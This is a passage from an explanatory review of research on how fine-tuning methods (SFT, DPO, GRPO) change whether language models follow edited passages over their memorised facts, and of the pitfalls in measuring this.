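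The mixed SFT recipe follows *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*. The amount of training also differed. The SFT runs made two passes over 1,500 examples, DPO made three passes over 4,500 pairs, and GRPO ran for 200 steps.

### The test and its results

The test items come from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs facts with false alternatives. In the first pass, the model completed 4,000 unfinished statements such as "The capital of Australia is", and got 1,089 right. In the second pass, the prompt gave the false statement before the unfinished one, as in "The capital of Australia is Perth. The capital of Australia is". Pandere and colleagues used the same format for their short prompt. A model can follow the false statement just by copying, because the prompt repeats the sentence.

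GRPO raised the score it rewarded, word overlap with the right answers, from 0.442 to 0.563 on HotpotQA, but the update rate hardly changed. The result was the same in larger and different models. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the overlap score rose by 0.104 and the update rate changed by an average of −0.002 over four runs. In Llama 3.2 3B, the overlap score rose by 0.081 and the update rate went from 0.596 to 0.598.

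Conflict SFT gained 0.063 over the starting model and 0.044 over the SFT control, so about 0.019 of its gain came from supervised tuning without any conflicts. GRPO gained about the same amount with the evidence prompt. Some of that 0.019 may come from how responses are scored. Responses that name both cities count towards both answers, so a model that learns to stop after "Perth" gets a higher update rate without changing its preference.

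For the two repeated GRPO recipes, the 95% confidence intervals for the gain include zero. That alone doesn't show that the gains are small, because a very noisy experiment would also give such an interval. Gupta and Gupta therefore ran an equivalence test. This test assumes an effect at least as large as some chosen size, rather than no effect as in an ordinary significance test, and checks whether the results contradict that assumption.

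They compared the GRPO gains with 0.044, the gain of conflict SFT over its control. If GRPO with the evidence prompt truly raised the update rate by 0.044, four runs would show evidence this strong for a smaller gain only about 2% of the time. For GRPO with the plain answer reward, the probability is 0.01%. The evidence therefore supports gains smaller than 0.044, but it doesn't establish that they are exactly zero.

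Only two recipes had repeat runs with new random seeds, and those repeats don't show what a longer run or other data would do. The other three GRPO recipes had one run each, so there is no estimate of how much their gains, which were all below 0.02, would vary.

### What DPO was trained to prefer

The DPO pairs come from ConFiQA, which Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built for both testing and training. They took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, so that models would probably know them, and had GPT-4 write a factual description of each subject. They then replaced the answer, along with its aliases and inflected forms, throughout the text. ConFiQA has three parts with 6,000 items each:

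- single-step questions with one changed fact
- questions that take two to four steps, with one changed fact
- questions that take two to four steps, with every fact in the chain changed

One item in the last part asks who is head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the edited text, Moore is American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić. The preferred response uses these false facts to reach "Željko Komšić", and the rejected response uses the true facts to reach "Charles III". Both follow the same template, so they differ only in the facts they use.

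A DPO model trained on such pairs has practised exactly the choice that an edited-passage test measures. ConFiQA also tests it on the same kind of passage. The effect of this shows when the 1.5B versions are compared across three tests:

| Test (update rate) | Starting model | GRPO, evidence prompt | SFT, mixed | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.558 | 0.595 | 0.602 | 0.646 |
| FaithEval, counterfactual part | 0.684 | 0.689 | 0.696 | 0.716 |
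| ConFiQA, single-step | 0.586 | 0.590 | 0.904 | 0.964 |

DPO gained 0.378 on ConFiQA but only 0.032 on FaithEval. Across the five models that Gupta and Gupta trained with DPO, ConFiQA rates started between 0.362 and 0.586 and ended between 0.942 and 0.980. On FaithEval, conflict SFT did about as well as DPO in Llama 3.2 3B (0.784 versus 0.779).

The mixed SFT model's 0.904 on ConFiQA is also very high for a method that seemed much weaker on CounterFact. Only 52 of its responses gave either answer, and 47 of those gave the passage's. With so few responses, the true rate could easily be as high as DPO's.

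DPO's effect on ordinary question answering varied by model. The HotpotQA score barely changed in the 1.5B model (0.442 before and 0.444 after), fell from 0.566 to 0.536 in the 3B model, and fell by 0.095 in Llama. GRPO had raised Llama's score by 0.081, so GRPO looks better than DPO for that model on ordinary questions, although DPO looks better on questions with edited passages.

In a more controlled comparison, Bi and colleagues trained four instruct models with DPO on ConFiQA's pairs, and separately with SFT on only the preferred responses. The table shows the follow rate on single-step questions.

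| Model | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

They conclude that SFT doesn't teach the model a general aim of following the text, and that DPO does because it compares a good response with a bad one. The argument is plausible, since SFT never directly lowers the probability of the remembered answer. But it's odd that SFT changed so little on the kind of question it trained on. Supervised training on edited passages had sharply reduced T5's memorization ratio, and mixed SFT did well on ConFiQA in the later experiment. The SFT runs here may have trained the model too little.

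When Bi and colleagues tested the DPO models on TruthfulQA without passages, multiple-choice scores changed by about two points at most. DPO therefore seems to have preserved the models' stored knowledge while changing when they relied on it.

### A direction found before training

Gupta and Gupta also asked whether the successful recipes had created a new mechanism or strengthened an existing one. They ran the starting model on conflict items and recorded its hidden state at the last token of the prompt, in layer 21 of 28. They then averaged the states for items where the model followed the passage and subtracted the average for items where it answered from memory. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that points from memory towards the passage.

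During generation, they added a multiple of this direction to the hidden state or subtracted one. As a control, they did the same with random directions of equal length. The table shows ConFiQA results for the 1.5B models. Each score is the share of the fixed known set on which the model gave only the passage's answer.

| Model | Intervention | Grounding direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
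| Starting model | Add 20 | 0.569 | 0.460 |
| DPO | Subtract 50 | 0.425 | 0.701 |
| SFT, conflict | Subtract 50 | 0.267 | 0.672 |

With no intervention, the starting model scored 0.467 and the DPO model 0.759 on the same 137 items. Adding 20 recovered 35% of DPO's gain without training. It corrected 14 answers and made no correct answer wrong, and scores on two general benchmarks changed no more than chance would explain. Adding 30 recovered 40%, but it changed the model's other predictions by more than the limit the researchers had adopted from earlier work. Rewording the prompt to present the passage as something Bob said and ask for the answer "in Bob's opinion" gave a score of 0.555, nearly as high as adding 20 did.

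The addition is good evidence that the direction affects which source the model uses, and that an instruct model can follow passages more than it normally does. The subtraction is harder to interpret. It lowered conflict SFT to 0.267, far below the starting model, so it removed more than the effect of training. If following a passage depends on this direction in every version of the model, subtracting it would damage them all, whatever training had changed. Subtracting the same amount from the starting model would help to settle this. The subtraction also left the DPO model giving neither answer, or both, on 41% of items, compared with 27% for a random direction.

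Other measurements are consistent with reuse. The direction computed from each trained model was almost the same as the original. The attention heads that mattered most were also largely the same, as Pandere and colleagues found when they compared base and instruct models. During DPO, the update rate on ConFiQA rose from 0.577 to 0.932 in the first 160 of 800 steps, then to 0.961 by the end, while the direction hardly changed. The rate did not show the late fall that Goyal and colleagues found in supervised tuning. Such a fall would be surprising here, because every preference pair penalises the remembered answer and recall never helps.

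Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that these results don't rule out new mechanisms elsewhere in the model. They measured only the direction and the heads.

### When the reward did favour the passage

If the training target explains DPO's advantage, GRPO should do better when it rewards the edited passage's answer. One recipe used this reward, and the update rate rose from 0.558 to 0.566.

This result is the hardest to explain by what the reward favours alone, but it comes from a single run. Gupta and Gupta report that the rewarded score rose for the recipe that rewarded ordinary answers, but they don't say whether it rose for this one, so it isn't clear whether the model learned even its training task. Either it learned the task but what it learned didn't carry over to CounterFact, or the problem was in the training run.

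GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose responses all earn the same reward, which happened in 61.3% of groups on the training questions. On the test items, the share was only 6.0%, and 97.8% of the time at least one of eight responses gave the passage's answer. The starting model could evidently follow the passage on statements like those in the test, but it had much less chance to be rewarded for doing so on the training questions.

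Gupta and Gupta tried to fix this with a warm start, training on 200 supervised examples before reinforcement learning. The share of training groups with at least one passage answer rose from 38.0% to 45.3%. The update rate on CounterFact rose by 0.023 after the warm start and by another 0.001 after GRPO.

The warm start failed to reduce the share of groups with equal rewards, which stayed at about 62%. Groups without a single passage answer had become less common, so more groups must have tied for some other reason. Perhaps the model had started to answer some easy questions correctly all eight times, which gives GRPO no more training signal than eight failures. The paper doesn't identify which of the five GRPO recipes followed the warm start. If that recipe used unedited passages, the extra successes wouldn't have taught the model to prefer the passage in a conflict.

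### Puzzle models that learn from their successes

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied the same limit in models whose knowledge they could control. They trained small models, most with 10.7 million parameters, from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit, and the player has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so only the hammer works. A failed attempt always gives the response "nothing", so a player whose key fails has to guess whether the key jammed or the lock changed.

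After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes 44%, so the best player switches to it after the second failure.

The training games came from a scripted player that switched with exactly these probabilities. The models matched it closely, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding them for escaping in time. This lowered the hammer's probability to 10% after one failure and raised it to 77% after two. GRPO therefore raised the probability of whichever tool gave the better chance of escaping in time, even though the key had worked in most rewarded games.

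That held only when the starting model already switched often enough. In some training sets, the researchers made early switching rare, with rates from one in 23 to one in 23,000 decisions after two failures. At one in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning made the hammer even less likely.

Near the boundary, most runs either learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle in the test or learned nothing. Of 210 runs, 53 learned all nine, 138 learned none, and only 19 fell in between. What best predicted the outcome was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. If a single attempt does so with probability q, a group of N attempts includes a success with probability

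1 − (1 − q)^N

Adding this up over every group in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. The model had a 50% chance of learning to switch when that number was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80.

This explains why larger groups did worse with the same total of 102,400 attempts. The third column below shows 5% of the number of groups, because the hammer can work only where the lock has changed.

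| Attempts per group | Groups | Groups where the hammer can win | Runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | about 1,280 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | about 320 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | about 80 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | about 20 | 1 of 10 |

With groups of 256, even a success in every possible group would give fewer than 35 successes. When the same 400 problems were shown eight times each, all ten runs succeeded, up from one in ten. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs also learned the switch that appeared in one in 232 decisions, which had seemed out of reach. This was almost exactly what the count predicted.

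Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the learning rate, the optimiser, the form of GRPO and the size of the model, up to 85 million parameters. These changes affected how many successful groups were needed, but the number of successful groups still predicted success better than the number of attempts or problems. They couldn't run the experiment on a large pretrained model, because the one they tried, OLMo 3 7B, won only 60% of ordinary games. Nearly all its losses came from replies that weren't valid actions.

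### How far the puzzle explains the language models

In both experiments, the starting model's behaviour limits what GRPO can learn. In the puzzle, the model can learn everything in one run and nothing in another with the same settings, so a single run is weak evidence. A second run of the recipe that rewarded edited answers might have turned out quite differently.

But the number of successes doesn't obviously explain why GRPO failed on the Qwen model. GRPO uses at least one group per step, so 200 steps give at least 200 groups. If 38% of them contained the passage's answer, at least 76 groups succeeded, and the warm start would raise that minimum to about 90. Both numbers are well above the puzzle's threshold of 35. That threshold can't be applied directly to a language model, but if the number of successes were the explanation, the extra successes from the warm start should have helped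 at least a little, and they added only 0.001.

The results may differ because the two counts include different kinds of success. In the puzzle, a group counts only if an attempt abandons the familiar tool and succeeds. The Qwen count includes any group with the passage's answer, which on an unedited passage is also the remembered answer. A thousand groups in which the successful answer is the remembered "Canberra" would contain no example of following the passage against memory. This could explain the warm-start result if the GRPO recipe used unedited passages. It couldn't explain the result of the recipe that rewarded edited answers unless that recipe also had too few successes.

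The experiments also differed in how closely the training matched the test. The puzzle models were trained and tested on the same kinds of obstacle, and once a model learned to switch, it did so even on obstacles where it had almost never tried the alternative. The Qwen model was trained on long question-answering prompts but tested on a bare repeated sentence. Running GRPO on statements like those in CounterFact, and rewarding the false answer, would show whether the model had failed to learn the behavior or had learned it but failed to transfer it.

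### Rewards that succeeded

Gupta and Gupta limit their conclusion to the GRPO recipes they tested, and cite work in which more targeted rewards improved models' use of passages. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the most relevant example, a method called CANOE, in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*. They had GPT-4o write 10,000 questions and passages from Wikidata facts. Half of the passages are counterfactual, and the model is always rewarded for giving the passage's answer.

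For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a full answer in sentences, then a short answer. It can earn one point for each of three things:

- The short answer exactly matches the passage's answer.
- The full answer, supplied in place of the passage, leads the model to the right short answer.
- The response has the required format.

The second point discourages the model from copying fragments of the passage. When Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers, the model began doing this even when a task called for a summary or an explanation.

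The table compares CANOE with SFT on the same 10,000 questions and with DPO on ConFiQA's pairs. Each score is the percentage of responses that contain the expected answer. In the first two tests, the expected answer is the one in the edited passage. The last column covers questions with unedited retrieved documents.

| Model | Training | ConFiQA | FaithEval, counterfactual part | Retrieved documents |
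|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 58.2 | 52.0 | 44.8 |
| | SFT | 70.3 | 43.0 | 21.0 |
| | DPO | 72.9 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| | CANOE | 80.9 | 74.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 61.0 | 56.1 | 45.3 |
| | SFT | 69.8 | 50.3 | 41.7 |
| | DPO | 70.6 | 45.7 | 43.7 |
| | CANOE | 75.2 | 70.5 | 50.2 |

Here reinforcement learning came first, while SFT and DPO were nearly level on ConFiQA. This ranking differs from the one in the nine-recipe experiment and makes it unlikely that GRPO is inherently poor at teaching context reliance. CANOE's model was trained on 10,000 questions twice, which gave about 20,000 groups of seven responses. By the end of training, 70.3% of Llama's short answers were right, so its training must have included a great many correct responses.

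The comparison favours CANOE somewhat, because its models answered the test questions with the same detailed prompt they had trained with, including the reasoning step, while the other models had different prompts. Testing the untrained models with CANOE's prompt would show how much of the gain comes from training. Prompts and scoring clearly affect ConFiQA results. Untrained Llama 3 8B got 69.7% on the single-step questions here, compared with 35.8% in Bi and colleagues' experiment, whose stricter scoring excluded responses that also gave the remembered answer.

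The counterfactual passages helped but don't account for most of the improvement. When Si and colleagues replaced them with factual ones, Llama's average over five short-answer tests fell from 73.1 to 67.8, still far above its 51.9 without this training. Those tests include ordinary questions as well as edited passages, so the averages don't show how context reliance itself would change. The model trained on factual passages may have learned mainly to find and format answers.

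When given no passage, CANOE's models answered FaithEval's science questions about as well as they had before training. As with Context-DPO, the models followed false passages more often without losing the correct answers.

In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) reward a different step, finding the relevant text in documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The model first lists the numbered chunks it considers relevant, then answers. A reward for the answer alone gives the model little guidance on which chunks to choose. Suppose a question needs four chunks, the answer is right only if the model has picked all of them, and it picks each one 10% of the time. Picking any one of them leads to a reward only when the model also picks the other three, which happens once in a thousand attempts. Rewarding each correct chunk separately lets the model learn from every correct pick.

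The practical version scores the list by how many of the needed chunks it contains, with a smaller penalty for unnecessary ones. If this score is F, between 0 and 1, and the answer reward is a, the total is

a + 0.1 × F + 0.9 × a × F

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 73.17 to 88.90 on RULER-QA, a test of answering questions from long texts. When training rewarded only its answers, the model soon stopped getting better at finding the right chunks.

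On an edited passage with "Perth" as the reference answer, a model that lists the right chunk would earn a reward of 2 for answering "Perth" and 0.1 for answering "Canberra". On an unedited passage, "Canberra" earns 2 whether the model read it or remembered it, as long as it lists the right chunk. *LongRLVR* trains on ordinary documents, so its reward trains the model to find evidence without requiring it to favor that evidence over its memory. The citation recipe in the nine-recipe experiment had a similar reward on a smaller scale and raised the update rate by only 0.004.

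*EvidenceRL* (Tamo and colleagues, 2026) also adds an explicit reward for grounding answers in evidence to GRPO. Gupta and Gupta cite it as another case that their result does not cover.

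## What a passage-edit test can and cannot show

An edited-passage test can show whether editing the passage changed the model's answer. If two prompts are identical except for the passage, and the model answers "Canberra" to one and "Perth" to the other, the edit caused the change, unless the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities, in which case chance could also have caused it. Experimenters therefore either make the model choose the most probable token every time or ask each question repeatedly.

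That conclusion covers one model, one question and one edit, so broader claims need more evidence. For instance, *FIDES* (2026), which proposes a way to make models follow retrieved evidence, treats any drop in accuracy on contradicting passages as a failure to follow the evidence. But some of the drop can come from trouble reading the edited text, as Longpre and colleagues found with their extractive model.

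### Responses that a ratio leaves out

Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, each with an edited passage.

| Model | Passage's answer | Remembered answer | Anything else | Memorization ratio | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| B | 200 | 50 | 250 | 0.2 | 40% |

The memorization ratio is the same for both, although Model A gives the passage's answer twice as often. The follow rate shows this difference, but it does not distinguish refusals from remembered answers. If further training turned 100 of Model B's refusals into "Canberra", its follow rate would stay at 40% while its memorization ratio rose to 0.43.

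The simplest remedy is to publish the counts for every type of answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* counts passage answers, remembered answers and "neither" separately, then repeats its analysis with every "neither" counted first as memory and then as the passage. Counting Model B's "neither" answers these two ways gives follow rates of 40% and 90%. Model A's 80% lies between them, so the counts don't show which model would follow the passage more often if both always gave either the passage answer or the remembered one.

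It also helps to read the leftover responses. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of them from ordinary name swaps. Nearly half were invented answers that appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, when an edited passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", T5 answered "the oiled bird". But a fifth were variants of the original or substitute answer that the exact-match rule had missed.

Looser scoring, such as searching each response for the two answers, makes other mistakes. Gupta and Gupta scored responses this way, and a common problem was a model that answered the question and then rambled until it mentioned the other answer. They also had a larger Qwen model judge 400 of the responses. The two methods agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.51 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). One of the researchers then labelled 100 responses without seeing either verdict.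 The sample deliberately included many responses on which the methods disagreed. The labels matched the judge's on 78 responses and the word search's on 53. DPO still had an advantage when the judge scored the responses, but the researchers did not check the SFT and GRPO results this way.

A model may change its answer after reading a passage without adopting the passage's answer. In *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models* (2024), Zhou, Li and colleagues gave models unedited passages on questions the models had answered wrongly from memory. On RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset, a version of Mistral 7B tuned on Alpaca switched to the right answer 23.6% of the time and to a new wrong answer 54.6% of the time. Counting every changed answer as reliance on the passage would put its reliance at 78%.

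### Which questions count as known

Restricting a test to facts the model knows is a problem when comparing two models that know different facts. In this example, both models follow the passage equally often on the facts they both know.

| Questions | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Known to both models | 280 of 400 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Known to this model only | 90 of 100 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
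| Whole known set | 370 of 500 (74%) | 460 of 600 (76.7%) |

The second model seems to rely on passages more only because its known set contains more facts that a passage easily overrides. Something similar could well happen in practice, since a fact that only one of two models knows is probably obscure and weakly stored.

Comparing the models on shared questions removes the distortion. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues compared five recent models this way, keeping only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Of 142 suitable questions, 86 passed. The drawback is that the test is smaller and covers only facts all five models know.

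Asking each question several times also keeps lucky guesses out of the known set. If a model is asked 1,000 four-option questions once each, knows the answers to half and guesses the rest, it will guess about 125 correctly, and these will make up a fifth of its known set. *FutureBench* (2026), a test built on questions about dated events, asks each question only once without a passage, to avoid repeating this check across models.

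Differences between question sets are sometimes too small to explain a gap between two models. Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of Mistral on biomedical questions that each version had answered wrongly from memory. The first version corrected 41.5% of its 661 wrong answers, and the second corrected 61.2% of its 610. If all 610 questions were among the 661, the first version's rate on those shared questions could be at most 45%, still far below the second's.

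To compare versions of one model, researchers usually select facts the model can recall before training and keep that set fixed. But training may erase some of those facts. Suppose a model follows 60 of 100 edited passages and answers the other 40 from memory, and training then erases 20 of those 40 facts. If the model now takes those 20 answers from the passage, its follow rate rises to 80%, although it has no greater preference for passages over memory.

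Repeating the questions without passages after training would test whether the model had forgotten the answers. Gupta and Gupta made a similar check when they added their "grounding direction" to the starting model's hidden states. At moderate strengths, recall stayed between 31.2% and 32.4%, compared with 31.6% without the added direction. At the highest strength, recall fell to 28.2%, so forgetting may explain a little of the effect at that strength.

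Even with a fixed known set, the update rate's denominator can change, because the rate excludes responses that give neither answer or both. When Gupta and Gupta subtracted the direction from a trained model, more of its responses were excluded for this reason, and the subtraction appeared to lower reliance on the passage by only 0.040. When they instead divided the number of responses that gave only the passage's answer by the size of the whole known set, the estimated drop was 0.162, about four times as large.

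### When the answer stays the same

If the model answers "Canberra" with both the original and the edited passage, it may not have used the passage. Or it may have read the claim about Perth and rejected it, or misread the sentence. An editing error can also produce this result, for instance if the program left one "Canberra" in the text.

The experimenter can often tell whether a model rejected the passage's claim or misread it by then asking which city the passage names as the capital. If the model says "Perth", it can find and read the claim, so an inability to do so doesn't explain its first answer. Telling the model to use only the document is a similar check, and the models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* nearly always passed it.

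A model's probabilities can show an effect of the edit that its final answer does not. Longpre and colleagues found that when T5 kept its original answer after the edit, its confidence fell in 62% to 76% of cases, depending on the question set. Its confidence would not have changed if T5 had made no use of the edited words, and would have fallen about half the time if the edits had only shifted it at random.

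One can measure the shift with log-odds, here the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Perth" to the probability of "Canberra". The next table assumes that these are the only possible answers.

| Case | Probability of "Perth", original passage | Probability of "Perth", edited passage | Answer to edited passage | Shift in log-odds | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.1 | 0.1 | Canberra | 0 | 0 |
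| Partial effect | 0.1 | 0.4 | Canberra | 1.79 | 0.06 |
| Strong effect | 0.1 | 0.9 | Perth | 4.39 | 0.37 |

The first two models have the same follow rate, but the edit clearly affected the second. A little more training could switch the second model's answer, so the change in a follow rate depends partly on how many items start with the two answers almost equally likely. Gupta and Gupta found some support for this among items where the starting model didn't yet follow the passage. The gap between the two answers' log-probabilities helped predict which of those items' answers DPO would change (AUROC 0.72).

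The last column uses a measure from Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. They first define the persuasion score of a passage, which is the sum over all possible answers of

p(answer | passage, question) × log[ p(answer | passage, question) ÷ p(answer | question) ]

Here p(answer | question) is the probability averaged over all the passages in the test. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over those passages. A score of zero means the choice of passage does not affect the model's probabilities. The table uses two equally likely passages, so the highest possible score is log 2, or about 0.69.

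Unlike the memorization ratio, susceptibility gives a separate figure for each question and doesn't require a conflict or a clear final answer. Pythia 6.9B was significantly more susceptible when questions used made-up names rather than real ones for 73 of 122 kinds of open question, as one would expect if stored knowledge makes a model less responsive to the passage.

However, the score doesn't show which answer a passage favors. Both a passage that makes "Canberra" more probable and one that makes the model say "Sydney" can raise it. For each kind of question, Du and colleagues used 600 short statements, only six of which mentioned any particular name. A score for Australia would therefore mostly average over statements about other countries, and could be high because irrelevant text easily distracts the model. To save computation, they used only next-token probabilities, which can't distinguish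 two answers that begin with the same token. They tested only Pythia base models, so their scores don't measure the effect of fine-tuning.

Internal measurements can show whether information about the conflict is present before the model answers. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), Zhao, Du and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of Llama 3 8B to tell whether a passage agreed with the model's remembered answer or had a swapped name. The classifiers did no better than chance in the early layers, but their accuracy rose from about the eighth layer and reached about 90% around the fourteenth. Other classifiers that predicted whether the model would use the passage or its memory did best around the sixteenth. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), a fuller study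 from the same project, reports a similar mid-layer conflict signal in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source. This is plausible, but swapping a name also makes a passage less coherent, and the classifier could be detecting that instead. A good control would be to run the classifier on swapped passages about facts the model hasn't learned. If it still classified them as conflicts, it would be detecting odd text. The accuracy figure also covers conflict items in general. To separate ignored passages from rejected ones, the researchers would need to report accuracy for the items where the answer stayed the same.

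The model's own explanation can also help show whether it ignored the passage. Luo and colleagues asked for a short justification before each answer, and another model judged whether it pointed out the conflict. Only about a third of responses did, and those were much more likely to keep the remembered answer. If a model writes that the passage wrongly names Perth and then answers "Canberra", it evidently did not ignore the passage.

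A response that doesn't mention the conflict is harder to interpret. Gemini and the two open models in the study mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user, while Claude did the opposite. Some responses pointed out the conflict but still adopted the passage's answer, which Luo and colleagues call flagged adoption. A follow rate would not distinguish flagged adoption from silent adoption, where the response repeats the false claim without comment.

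### What a comparison of training methods must hold fixed

Even a perfect measurement of two released models would not show which training method caused the difference between them. The comparison also has to hold these things fixed:

- the starting weights
- the training questions and passages, including where the passage appears in the prompt
- the response that earns credit when passage and memory disagree
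- the amount of training and the effort spent on choosing its settings
- the test questions, known set and scoring rule
- the test prompt, since templates and repeated sentences can change the follow rate by themselves

Gupta and Gupta started every run from the same weights, but they note that the objective, data and amount of training varied together, so their results compare complete training recipes and can't separate the effects of these three factors. Their best-controlled comparison is between supervised tuning with conflicting passages and supervised tuning without them.

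Matching the amount of training is difficult because no single number measures it. Two runs with the same number of examples can use very different amounts of computation, especially when the model generates its own responses in one of them. The distance the weights moved is not a substitute measure either. Gupta and Gupta found that the weights of their supervised controls had moved further than those of the DPO models, although DPO changed behaviour much more.

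A comparison also needs several training runs. Gupta and Gupta's first GRPO run with the evidence prompt raised the update rate with a p-value of 0.007, but the average gain over four runs was less than half as large. The p-value came from comparing two particular models across many questions, so it was little help in predicting what another training run would produce.

### When following the passage is wrong

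Two experiments can make the same edit and give opposite scores to the same answer. *When to Trust Context* (2025) changes the answer in a passage but still counts the original as correct. One question asks which year's census put the population of Lukhi, a village in Iran, at 35. The correct answer is 2006, but the edited passage says 1966. A model that answers "1966" fails this test but would pass one that measures faithfulness to the passage. A user would probably have little reason to trust the model's memory of such an obscure fact over a document, unless something else suggested that the document was wrong.

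The passage's source matters as well as what the user wants. The same sentence about Perth could appear in any of these:

| Passage | What the user wants | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| A novel set in an alternative Australia | The facts of the story | Perth |
| A reliable report that the capital has moved | The current capital | Perth |
| A retrieved web page with a mistake | The current capital | Canberra, with a note about the mistake |

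A high follow rate on the first two and a low one on the third would show good judgement. The first two alone can't show this, because a model that copied every passage would do equally well on them. *FutureBench* describes an earlier benchmark, ClashEval, that tests both whether false evidence overrides a correct answer and whether correct evidence repairs a wrong one.

Zhou and colleagues propose a general ranking in which the user's instructions come first, then the passage, then the model's memory. If the passage gives Australia's capital as Perth and the model's memory gives Canberra, the model should answer "Perth". If the user also says to suppose that the capital is Darwin, it should answer "Darwin". They rank the passage above memory because memory goes out of date, and they exclude irrelevant passages, which they treat as noise.

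They acknowledge that memory may be more reliable when the retrieved text is flawed. Their ranking assumes that retrieved text is generally helpful, since otherwise there would be little reason to retrieve it. That assumption is sensible for a well-maintained collection of documents but risky for the open web, where a test based on this ranking would give full marks to a model that repeated a mistaken page.

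Most edited-passage tests cover only the lower half of the ranking. Zhou and colleagues tested the upper half with questions that state a false assumption and passages that support both the true answer and the answer that follows from the assumption. Base Mistral 7B scored 48.2 out of 100 for giving the answer that follows from the assumption. Tuning on Alpaca lowered the score to 28.4, while tuning on Alpaca plus about 7,400 examples that taught the ranking raised it to 89.4. Both versions used supervised tuning, so the difference between them came from the added examples.

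Luo and colleagues add that the best response may depend on what the user will do with it. A false health claim does more harm in an official leaflet than in someone's private notes, so they expect a careful model to refuse or point out the mistake more often when the text is for a leaflet. None of their five models fully matched this expectation. A scoring rule that allows only "Perth" or "Canberra" cannot record a response that completes the task and also corrects the error.

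### A fair comparison of SFT and RLHF

A fair experiment would start with one base model and give it just enough supervised tuning to answer questions. Every later version would start from that saved model, and one copy would receive no further training. Labellers would then rank several responses to each training prompt, with the passage in front of them and enough time to read it.

The SFT version would train on the responses that the labellers ranked highest. The RLHF version would train a reward model on the full rankings, with the passage in its input, and then use the same prompts for reinforcement learning. Unlike SFT, RLHF would use the rejected responses and train on new responses of its own. To help separate these two differences, a third version would generate several responses to each prompt with the saved model, then use supervised tuning on the response that the reward model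 scored highest. If this version behaved like the RLHF model, the feedback would probably explain more of the difference between the SFT and RLHF models than the reinforcement learning algorithm would.

The labelling rule needs to vary as well. In half of the runs, labellers would prefer the passage's answer whenever it conflicted with the facts, and in the other half they would prefer the true answer. With only one rule, the experiment could show only what RLHF does under one set of preferences. The prompts' description of the passage's source would be the same under both rules.

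Each combination would need at least four complete runs, with a new reward model in each RLHF run. The researchers would give each method the same number of trial runs for choosing its settings. They would save the models often during training, since context reliance can rise and then fall. They would choose the final versions by their performance on separate unedited passages, because choosing them by follow rate, the outcome being measured, would bias the comparison.

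The test would use facts that appear nowhere in the later training. Before that training, the researchers would ask the saved model each question several times without a passage and fix the set of facts it knows. Each known fact would then have an original passage, a coherent false one, a paraphrase and a version with the answer deleted. After training, the researchers would repeat the questions without passages to check for forgetting. They would publish how many responses give the passage's answer, the remembered answer, both or neither, along with the log-odds. They would also have people check a sample of responses without knowing which model wrote each one.

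The main analysis would compare the methods separately under each labelling rule, and treat each training run, rather than each question, as one observation. The researchers would also decide in advance how small a difference they would regard as unimportant. The follow rates might look like this:

| Training | Labellers prefer the passage's answer | Labellers prefer the true answer |
|---|---|---|
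| No further training | 60% | 60% |
| SFT | 75% | 50% |
| RLHF | 90% | 30% |

In this invented result, RLHF raises context reliance under one rule and lowers it under the other, and both effects are larger than those of SFT. Two experiments that each used only one of the rules would therefore point to opposite conclusions about whether RLHF makes models follow passages. If the RLHF model's follow rate were 15 points above the SFT model's under both rules, that would be much better evidence that RLHF itself increases context reliance.
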